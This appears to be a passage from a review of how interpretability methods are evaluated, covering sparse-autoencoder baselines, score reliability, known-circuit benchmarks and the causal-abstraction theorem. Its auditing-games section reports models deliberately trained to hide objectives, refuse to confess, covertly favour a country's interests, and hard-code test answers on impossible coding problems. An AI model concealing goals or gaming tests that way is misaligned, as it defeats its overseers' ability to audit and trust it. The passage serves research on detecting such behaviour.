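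The editing result is harder to explain this way, because RAVEL uses the directions. A minimum cosine of 0.8 may leave the SAE more freedom than it seems to. Let r be a feature's random starting direction and f a true feature at right angles to it. The direction 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with f, so the SAE can learn a good deal about f. Raising the limit to 0.95 reduces the largest such cosine to 0.31, yet the editing score fell only to 0.68. Much of the editing success therefore doesn't seem to require accurate directions.

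Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs. They recommend training all three versions alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap on each test. Chanin's results suggest that better tests would help with the easiest cases. On sae-probes, the SAE with random weights scored 0.745 and the original scored 0.881, a gap more than 40 times the standard deviation across seeds. But a fully random SAE is easier to detect than a partly random one.

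### Good reconstruction without the true features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether good reconstruction means an SAE has found the true features. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of features and sparsity.

When all the true features were equally common, three of four architectures explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One recovered only 3 of 3,200, counting a feature as recovered if some SAE direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it. The fourth architecture, TopK, which fixes the number of active features per sample, recovered 99.9 per cent. The task was therefore solvable, and the other three architectures reconstructed the same data in different ways.

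When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, the SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. This can happen because the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all activity, so an SAE loses little by leaving out most of the rest.

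Reconstruction may still be useful for ranking SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the experiment on SynthSAEBench, again with about 20 active features:

| Architecture | Explained variance | Average best cosine with true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

Here the SAE with the higher explained variance also found more of the true features, although an explained variance of 0.80 clearly doesn't prove that an SAE has found them. TopK's advantage may not carry over to real networks, since partly random versions of it remained competitive with the trained version on Gemma.

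### The reliability of automated descriptions

A researcher who picks out the weekday feature because it has a high interpretability score needs that feature's own score to be reliable, not only the average for the SAE. To check this, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly while changing one step of the procedure at a time. They used roughly 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and four ways of scoring a description:

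- **Simulation:** how well a language model can use the description to predict the strength of the feature's activations.
- **Detection:** how well it can pick out the texts that activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing:** how well it can tell whether the marked words in a text are the ones that activate the feature.
- **Purity:** whether the strongest activations occur only on texts that express the described concept.

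They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC),

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within),

where σ²_between is the variance between different features and σ²_within is the variance of one feature's score across repetitions. If the first is 0.03 and the second 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which counts as good. If the values are the other way round, it is 0.25, and most of the difference between two features' scores is noise. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when the features hardly differ consistently at all.

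Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus.

| Step changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random sample of example texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

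Rewording a description changed the rankings least, except under fuzzing. The rankings may be less stable than this suggests, because the same language model wrote and scored the paraphrases. Changing the example texts changed the rankings much more. In each repetition, van der Ben and colleagues drew 10 texts at random from the 100 that activated a feature most and wrote a new description from them. Under simulation and purity, a feature's score in one repetition gave essentially no information about its score in the next.

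Lists of the best features were just as unstable. When features were ranked by simulation, detection or purity, the top ten from two samples overlapped about as much as two random lists would. With 250 features, two random lists of ten share 0.4 features on average, so most pairs share none.

Changing the source of the texts is a less clear-cut test, because some of the variation in scores reflects real specialisation. A feature for computer code, for example, should score differently on Wikipedia than on GitHub. But scores also differed between the Pile and C4, and specialisation is a less likely explanation there because both are broad collections that consist largely of web text.

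Chanin's finding that autointerp is reliable, with a standard deviation of 0.004, is consistent with these results because that figure is for the average over 1,000 features. If each feature's score varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average would have a standard deviation of only 0.1/√1,000, or about 0.003. The average can therefore be reliable enough to compare two SAEs even when individual scores are too noisy to choose a feature.

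Even comparisons between SAEs may be unreliable if two papers use different procedures. In van der Ben and colleagues' analysis, the four procedural choices together explained more of the variance in every score on both models than the SAE's architecture did. This comparison is somewhat uneven because it sets four sources of variance against one. But even for detection on Apertus, where architecture mattered most, it explained 11 per cent of the variance, while the choice of texts alone explained 50 per cent.

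Before interpreting any scores, they suggest repeating the evaluation with new samples of texts and treating the results with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. Comparing the descriptions is not enough, because they remained similar in meaning even when the scores changed.

### High recovery scores from noise

Researchers can test validity against known features, but the score that measures how well a method recovers them can also mislead. A common score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each true factor with a different learned feature, choosing the pairs that correlate best, and averages the absolute correlations. This version compares activations across a sample of inputs, whereas Chanin's measure of true quality compares directions. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues,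 2026) found that 25 of 62 papers on related methods used it.

An encoder that ignored its input and produced random numbers had an MCC of 0.83 when there were half as many random features as samples. Most readers would take a score that high as strong evidence of recovery.

The inflation comes from choosing the best match and scoring it on the same data. A random feature's correlation with a true factor averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n for n samples. The best of m random features will be well above zero, at roughly

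√(2 ln m / n).

Suppose a researcher has 4,096 features and 200 samples. If the features are pure noise, each correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.07, and the highest of the 4,096 is about four standard deviations above zero, which gives a score of around 0.29. With 8,192 samples, the score is only about 0.045.

Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting MCC when there is more than one feature for every ten samples, but the formula suggests that this rule is too simple. The example with 8,192 samples has one feature for every two samples, the same ratio that produced 0.83 in their experiment, yet noise adds very little to the score. The 0.83 must therefore come from a much smaller sample, where the formula is also less accurate. Their other recommendation is more dependable. They advise computing the same score on random features, with the same numbers of features and samples,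 and reporting the result next to the real one.

MCC can be misleadingly high even with more data. An encoder that mixed all the true factors scored up to 0.97 when those factors were strongly correlated. An encoder that kept only one of ten factors scored 1.0, because MCC averages only over factors that are matched to a feature. The share of variance that a linear model can predict (R²) did better. It stayed near zero for random features, because the researchers fitted the model on one part of the data and scored it on another, and it fell when independent factors were missing. But R² is also high when every feature mixes several factors, so it can't show that any single feature stands for one concept.

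Random directions also score above zero on metrics that compare directions. In the 100-dimensional space that Korznikov and colleagues used, the best of 3,200 random directions should reach a cosine of about 0.35 with any given true feature. An average best cosine of 0.35 would therefore be no evidence of learning, but random directions would almost never pass a threshold of 0.8.

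## Models with known answers and expert explanations as references

Chanin could check the scores for sparse autoencoders because a generator supplied the true features. Researchers can similarly check circuit-finding methods by building a network whose circuit they know. They choose an algorithm, make a network follow it, run the method on that network, and count the true components the method finds and misses.

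Suppose a small network answers questions such as "which day is three days after Tuesday?" It has 50 connections, and its builders made 10 of them carry out the calculation. A search for those 10 returns 8 connections, 6 of them correct. Its precision, the share of returned connections that are correct, is 6/8, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of true connections that it found, is 6/10, or 0.60. Either number is easy to inflate alone, since returning a single correct connection gives perfect precision and returning all 50 gives perfect recall. Accuracy can also be high for a useless search, because one that returned nothing would be right about 40 of the 50 connections.

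Many methods score every connection and let the researcher choose the cut-off. Researchers usually evaluate these methods with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a random true connection scores higher than a random irrelevant one. A random ranking should get 0.5.

Counting missed connections separately from wrongly included ones shows how a search method fails. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested three search methods on 16 networks with known circuits, and missed connections made up 72 to 81 per cent of their errors.

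### Tracr and InterpBench

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. One of the programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "x a c x", it should output 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, one layer marks each token as "x" or not, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. The first and last layers do nothing, so a method that includes them in the circuit has made an error.

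Compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and each variable has its own dedicated directions. A search method could do well on them by exploiting these properties.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made the test more realistic by training new networks to follow the compiled programs. They started from the existing technique of interchange intervention training, which assigns each variable in the program to a component of the network. The technique replaces the variable's value with its value from another input, in both the program and the network, and trains the network to match the program's output.

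This technique never intervenes on the components without an assigned variable, so they can end up affecting the output, which would make the answer key wrong. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped the activations of unassigned components and penalised any change in the output. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result on all the validation data. The collection now has 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

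The answer key still depends on the type of intervention. A component with no assigned role may add a constant to the output. Swapping activations between inputs wouldn't reveal the constant, but setting the component to zero would remove it, so a search that used zero ablation could reasonably include the component even though it is marked irrelevant in the key.

The new networks' weights are distributed much more like those of ordinary trained networks than the compiled networks' weights are. Gupta and colleagues also removed the components that one search method rejected at several thresholds, and compared the resulting accuracy with that of ordinary networks trained on the same tasks. Over 11 tasks, the new networks matched the ordinary ones more closely than the compiled networks did. The new networks are still small, and each does a single task. Gupta and colleagues did not use them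 to test feature-finding methods because the networks have too few features to show superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

### Known circuits in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on larger models. Only one of its networks has a known circuit, a small one trained in the InterpBench manner to do the indirect-object task. The other circuit tests use GPT-2, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 on the indirect-object task, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Nobody knows the true circuits there, so the benchmark measures faithfulness:

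f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the model's preference for the right answer over the answer to an altered prompt. N is the full network, C is the circuit with everything else patched from the altered prompt, and ∅ is the network with every component patched. If m is 4 for the full network and 0 for the empty one, a circuit with m = 3 has a faithfulness of 0.75.

Mueller and colleagues calculate f for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the network, and summarise the curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better.

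In a second track, which also lacks a known answer, researchers try to find where a network stores a variable such as the carried digit in an addition. They propose an algorithm, patch the supposed carry variable from 30 + 47 into the model's run on 17 + 25, and check whether the answer changes from 42 to 32. On Gemma-2 the results were no better than chance. The methods may have missed the carry or, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge, the model may not have one.

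Because the circuit is known, researchers can check whether the methods that find the right connections also score higher on faithfulness. The table shows selected results for the indirect-object task.

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
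| Gradient approximation, average replacement values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Gradient approximation, values from the altered prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Similarity of connected components (no intervention) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 and the worst on the known circuit. Across the ten methods that Mueller and colleagues tested on all three networks, the correlation between the AUROC and CMD rankings is about zero for GPT-2 and 0.65 for Qwen. The AUROC values are imprecise, since three random rankings averaged 0.44 instead of 0.5, and this could explain the disagreement. Another possible explanation is that a method can be good at finding one network's circuit and bad at finding another's. A single known circuit can't show which explanation is right, and it gives little support for using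 faithfulness in place of a known circuit.

### The latest benchmark scores

Later entries have concentrated on the tests without known answers. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight new circuit methods from three teams, but its results table gives known-circuit scores only for older methods. Combining several methods gave the best CPR, and filtering out connections with inconsistent effects gave especially good CMD. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that another method, RelP, had the best CMD on three of five Llama-3.1 tasks.

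In the track for locating variables, the best entries used non-linear maps, which Arad and colleagues warn can find variables the network doesn't contain.

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) described the method that then led the circuit leaderboard. The method learns a ranking of components by gradient descent, training on circuits of random sizes. Its average CPR was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

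Circuits that exactly matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1. A score of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits' outputs favored the right answer more than five times as strongly as the full model's. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that push the output away from the right answer. Arora and colleagues point out that such overshooting can hide failures at other sizes. They also note that CPR gives most of its weight to large circuits. A random ranking gets about 0.25 only because its faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half the network to all of it, and the triangle under that rise has an area of ½ × 0.5 × 1.

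*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of summary metric can change which method ranks higher. It compares the paper's own method, JuntaLearner, with Matryoshka attribution's released circuits on the benchmark's 12 combinations of model and task. Matryoshka attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot, but a worse average CMD (about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner). Matryoshka's faithfulness also rose at smaller circuit sizes on average, so it did better on a third summary, which gives more weight to small circuits and no credit for overshoot.

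Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured how much removing a circuit damages its own task, and subtracted the average damage to other tasks to get the task-specific damage. In a separate comparison over 15 combinations of model and task, Matryoshka attribution was more faithful than JuntaLearner in eight, but removing JuntaLearner's circuits did more damage in twelve and more task-specific damage in thirteen. Each method did well on the quantity it was trained to improve. During training, Matryoshka attribution patches everything outside the circuit, while JuntaLearner patches the circuit itself.

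### Auditing games

Researchers can also train a model to show a behaviour without choosing the mechanism that produces it. In an auditing game, investigators who don't know what the training was meant to instil try to work it out from the finished model. The right answer describes a behaviour, such as "this model flatters its users". Investigators can find it without identifying any component of the model, so these games test how useful a tool is.

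Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a game in which human teams looked for a model's hidden objective. The model exploited flaws in the way it was rewarded and had been trained to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 19 to 99 per cent. People also can't play again once they know the answer.

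Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start each investigation with no memory of earlier ones. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours each, such as promoting itself or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess to it, which gave 56 models. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if another language model classified any of the guesses as matching the planted behaviour.

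| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat plus manual control of text completion, the user's turn or the start of the reply | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three techniques, with another model generating many varied prompts | 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% |
| Chat plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

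The second and third rows use the same ways of querying the model, but success rates rose by 17 to 23 percentage points when software automated more of the work. In two-thirds of runs that offered manual text completion, the agent never tried it. An audit can therefore fail because of the user's choices rather than the tool's limits.

An agent may fail to use evidence even when it is relevant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder found features in this model for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

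Success is also hard to attribute to one tool. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised detection of hidden opposition to AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8, but two of the automated prompting tools, which don't use the network's internals, reached 15. A null control would help here too, because an agent with no access to the model could still sometimes be right by including flattery or self-promotion among its ten guesses.

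### Expert explanations as the answer key

When a model has no planted answer to check against, researchers often use published explanations instead. *IBCircuit* (2026) scores search methods by whether they recover the circuits that earlier studies described for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks. But published circuits can contain unnecessary parts, as Shi and colleagues found for greater-than, and a method that correctly left out such a part would score lower. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports overlap with another circuit separately from recovery of behaviour because the two can differ.

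Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, studied the next step, explaining what the components do. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits:

- indirect objects in GPT-2 small
- indirect objects in Pythia-160M
- choosing a later year (greater-than)
- completing acronyms
- naming the colours of objects
- tracking which object is in which box

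The agent hypothesized what each component did, ran experiments to test its hypotheses, and revised them. Claude then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 matched the descriptions to those of the human experts.

Agreement was fairly high but rarely perfect. A simpler system that wrote its explanation in one go from a fixed set of results did about as well as the agent, although it couldn't test its ideas. Comparing only the final explanations gives no credit for better experiments.

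Some disagreements came from problems with the published accounts. Experts had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention only 42 per cent of the time. An agent that rejected the label would lose a point even though it might be correct.

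Agreement with the published explanation could also come from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the indirect-object circuit, it listed individual heads and their roles without running an experiment. The agent's analyses had not revealed this knowledge, as they never mentioned recognising the task and mostly avoided the original paper's terms. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of recall. Given only the box-tracking task, Claude guessed an algorithm close to the published one.

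To test whether memory explained the results, they mixed the experimental evidence with a scrambled version of itself. Performance fell sharply once the scrambled part exceeded 70 per cent, which would not be expected from recall alone. Below that level, performance barely changed, either because memory filled the gaps or because enough of the real pattern remained visible.

### Swapping components with the same function

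Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert. If two attention heads do the same job, giving one head the other's weights should hardly change the model's output. They swap the weights that control where a head looks (KQ) separately from those that control what it copies (OV), and define the distance between two heads as

distance = ½(√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV),

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the swap shifts the model's next-token probabilities.

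A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from heads in other groups. The silhouette score measures this. If a is a head's average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, the score is (b − a) / max(a, b). With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the score is 0.33.

On five of the tasks, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. Its best grouping for acronyms scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the experts' grouping, but this was the best of 15 attempts, so luck may have helped. On four tasks, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the experts' groupings, with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.74. On Pythia-160M, the correlation was only 0.03.

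The test checks whether heads belong together, not whether the description of their shared function is true. It could also group two heads that do different things, because swapping heads that barely affect the output changes little. Conversely, it could separate two heads that do the same job on signals encoded along different directions, because swapping them would break both. Heads with known roles would provide a positive control for either problem.

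### Do results on planted mechanisms transfer?

Planted answers avoid the memory problem, but they may be easier to find than anything a network learns by itself. AuditBench supports this, at least for behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. Their own success rates depended heavily on how they had planted the behaviour. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest type of model, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and in 22.2 per cent on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Tools that read or alter activations raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest type, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on the hardest. Results that don't transfer between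 two ways of planting the same behaviour may not transfer to behaviours that a network learns by itself.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison for circuits. They labelled 163 components in 84 InterpBench networks, using the source programs to establish what each component did. Their agent receives a circuit's components and some example inputs and outputs. It assigns each component one of five role labels, describes it in words, and says what the whole network does. They then ran the agent on ten components of a naturally learned Llama-3-8B circuit for adding three numbers.

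| Model behind the agent | Role labels, planted | Descriptions, planted | Whole task, planted | Descriptions, natural: correct, partly correct, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 6, 3, 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 8, 2, 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 1, 2, 7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | not tested |

An agent that always chose the most common role label would score 0.44, so the role-label scores are less impressive than they look. An agent can also score well on identifying the whole task without studying the mechanism. Khan and colleagues compared their agent with Claude Code, a general programming agent, on 31 of the networks. The two identified the task equally often, although Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 cases and in 4 never loaded it, inferring the task from the examples instead.

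Gemini had the best descriptions of the planted circuits and by far the worst of the natural one. With partly correct descriptions counted as half, Gemini's score fell from 0.59 to 0.20, while Claude's rose from 0.58 to 0.90 and GPT-5.4's from 0.46 to 0.75, so the natural circuit was not harder for every agent. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because human raters judged the natural circuit, while two language models judged the planted ones and the lower of their scores counted. The natural circuit's answer key also came from the researchers' own interventions, and the sample was small, with ten components from one circuit.

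Some components in Llama seemed to contain the answer when Khan and colleagues translated their activations into words, but changing these components had little effect on the output. Gemini often made errors because it treated them as causes. The planted benchmark gives agents little practice at rejecting such components, since it asks them to explain only components that its programs use. Its designers could add misleading components by training networks to carry the answer in a component that no later component uses.

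## How far the failure of a criterion generalises

A criterion that fails in one experiment may not fail in others, just as a method that explains planted circuits well may do badly on natural ones. If a criterion accepts a null control, the cause may be the criterion's definition, a small sample, or some peculiarity of the system under study. If a test finds no effect, the effect may have been too small for it to detect. A researcher needs to know which of these happened before assuming that the same failure will occur elsewhere.

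### Failures that more data can and cannot fix

In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, the descriptive test for maps between two language models accepted a map if either R² or CKA was above 0.5. Nulls passed on both scores, but for different reasons. When the researchers calculated R² on the data they had used to fit the maps, 80 per cent of the nulls passed on that score with 8 stimuli and 20 per cent with 8,192.

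Suppose each activation in the first model holds d = 512 numbers. The map then has 512 adjustable weights for every number it predicts, so it can fit 8 examples perfectly even if the targets are pure noise. For an ordinary least-squares fit to noise with n examples, where n is greater than d, the expected score is about

R² = d/n.

A map fitted to noise and scored on the same data has an expected R² of 0.5 for 1,024 examples and 0.06 for 8,192. The researchers also penalised large weights, which changes these values but not the direction of the effect. Scoring on fresh data is a quicker remedy, because the expected R² is then zero or less at any sample size.

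Neither remedy works for CKA, because its formula does not include the map. No experiment is needed to show that any other score calculated from the two sets of activations alone must have the same fault.

Another experiment in the same paper contains both kinds of error. The researchers fitted maps between pairs of simulated physical systems and proposed that a quantity conserved in the first system was also conserved in the second. In six null controls, they broke the symmetry behind the conservation law. A structural test, which compared measurements on the two systems, accepted five controls when scored on the 40 states used to fit the map, but only two when scored on 40 new states.

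Fresh data removed three of the five mistakes. A threshold strict enough to remove the other two would also have rejected at least one genuine transfer, because the best control had an error of 0.0405 and the worst genuine transfer had an error of 0.0463. The researchers then ran the second system and checked whether the proposed quantity stayed constant. That test accepted all six genuine transfers and rejected all six controls.

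### Repeating a failure on other people's systems

The same researchers also took a failure from their own simulations to systems they had not built. Physicists often try to replace a complicated system with a few variables. One common requirement, called closure, is that these variables predict their own future without reference to the original system. The researchers noticed that an absurd candidate meets it perfectly:

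Q(x) = 0.

This reduction maps every state to zero. The next value is also always zero, so the reduction's predictions are never wrong, even though it preserves no information about the original system.

They tested the empty reduction on a public collection of 137 published chaotic systems, keeping the threshold from their own experiments. Eight systems didn't suit the evaluation, mostly because their state was a function over time instead of a list of numbers. The empty reduction passed on 124 of the remaining 129. It failed on the other five because the original equations divided by zero or were otherwise undefined at the origin, and it passed on all five with a different reference point.

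A second empty reduction, which kept only the fast variables and discarded the slow ones, also passed closure perfectly on the researchers' own system, but it never passed on the 129 published systems. The fast variables in the researchers' system quickly decayed to zero, so predicting zero soon became correct, whereas those in the published systems keep moving. The researchers therefore dropped the claim that every empty reduction passes closure and kept the narrower claim that closure cannot distinguish a real reduction from a reduction to nothing.

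The difference between the two was predictable. The constant reduction passes because of how closure is defined, so its 124 passes mainly confirm that the software follows the definition. The fast variables passed because of a property of one system, and only testing other systems could show whether that property was common.

The proposed remedy has had a less complete test. It requires a reduction to preserve some chosen measurements of the original system, with a score of

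1 − (squared error in the reconstructed measurements) / (variance of the measurements).

A reduction must score above 0.5, but a constant can never score above 0 because it can't predict better than the average. Its rejection on all 129 systems therefore again follows from the definition. A more informative test used 24 artificial systems with known answers. Closure and preservation together accepted all 24 true reductions and none of 72 nulls, while closure alone accepted 47 of the nulls. On the published systems, the two together accepted nothing, not even the researchers' serious candidates, which were linear. The researchers think that linear reductions are unsuitable for such curved dynamics. Without a known good reduction as a positive control, the benchmark can't show whether the criterion would accept one.

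### The dispute over saliency maps

An older argument in computer vision also depended on the choice of test system. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. A map that stays the same can't be showing anything the network has learned.

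Maps made from plain gradients, which measure how the classifier's score responds to each pixel, changed substantially. Maps made by guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, and the guided maps still highlighted plausible parts of the image. They concluded that methods which fail such checks are unsuitable for finding faults in a model.

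For some methods, the verdict depended on the similarity measure. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network were randomised. The strength of the highlighting still correlated with the original, but the correlation fell to about zero when the comparison included whether each pixel counted for or against the decision.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the images could explain the result. Each image in the MNIST dataset contains only a handwritten digit. A random network that preserves shapes will produce a map of the digit, and a correct map of the trained network should also show the digit. The two maps can therefore match without any fault in the method.

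They designed tasks in which the right map for a trained network would look different from a random network's map. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, they put two photographs side by side, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and in the two-photograph task it highlighted the relevant photograph. Plain gradients did the same, so the check gave no reason to prefer either method.

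One counterexample refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is always independent of the model. But on ordinary images, someone looking at the map still can't tell whether the network was trained. The evidence from the new tasks also consists largely of example images, covers only two methods, and leaves out the check with shuffled labels. The dispute therefore supports a verdict on a method only for a particular task. A broader verdict would need a range of tasks where trained and random networks ought to produce different maps. The same caution applies to random baselines for sparse autoencoders, since a label that depends only on a token's identity may be just as correct for a random network.

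### When any network matches any algorithm

A proof that a criterion fails covers only the cases that satisfy its premises, although it seems to need no replication. The most far-reaching such proof concerns causal abstraction, which matches a network's activations to the variables of a simpler algorithm.

Suppose a network answers questions about weekdays, and the proposed algorithm stores the starting day as a variable S, then adds the number of days. A researcher runs the network on "three days after Tuesday" but replaces the part of the activations thought to hold S with the same part from a run on "one day after Friday". If the claim is right, the network should answer "Monday". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

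To find S, the researcher trains an alignment map that converts the activations into new coordinates, one or more of which should hold S. Most researchers use a linear map, such as a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on the map, every algorithm for a task matches every network that does the task, given five assumptions:

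- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the order the algorithm computes them.
- The network gives the right answers.

Because the activations identify the input, the map itself can recover the prompt, compute S, and store it in one coordinate while the others keep a record of the prompt. After the swap, the first coordinate holds "Friday" while the rest still identify the prompt about Tuesday. No ordinary prompt produces that combination, so the map's inverse can send it to any unused activations, including some that make the later layers output "Monday". The full proof repeats this step at each layer. The same argument works for any other algorithm that gives the right answers,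 so a perfect match is no evidence of which one the network uses.

The premises are plausible but idealised. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly keep all inputs distinct, but the proof assumes that computers store numbers with unlimited precision. The third assumption can fail if the final layer is too narrow to make every word the top answer, although language models seem able to produce all their words in practice. More importantly, the theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

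Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps to see how much of the problem appears in practice. For the indirect-object task, they used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their most flexible map reached almost perfect accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. Models with random weights don't meet the theorem's last assumption, so the result is evidence, separate from the theorem, that a flexible map can supply an ability the network lacks.

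They also used a small network that checks whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the intermediate results were no longer easy to find there. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer and exceeded 80 per cent even for a random network. One algorithm, which stored a copy of the first vector, failed with every map. Swaps gave the right answer only about half the time, the same as guessing. Further tests suggested that the activations contained the vector but the map was too small to use it.

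The obvious reply is to restrict the maps, for example to linear ones. During the training of the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability, while the most flexible map was almost perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues say this makes linear maps intuitively more credible, but they can't justify the intuition formally. Some concepts may also have non-linear representations, which a linear map would miss.

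Another reply is to require the map to generalise. The flexible maps failed when the training and test prompts used different names, but this failure did not show up on an ordinary test set with familiar names. The test data must therefore differ from the training data in a way that prevents a map from succeeding by memorisation.

The theorem doesn't apply to maps that have to be linear, so it doesn't refute the published results that used them. It doesn't support those results either, because a linear map can fail for other reasons.

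### The patching illusion

Even the simplest linear map, which picks out a single direction, can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that copies its input x to its output. The network has three hidden values, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. In normal operation, only h₃ carries x to the output, since h₁ has no effect on the output and h₂ is always 0.

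The table shows what happens when a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and copies in part of the hidden state from a run on x = 5. The last row extends their example.

| Part copied from the other run | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
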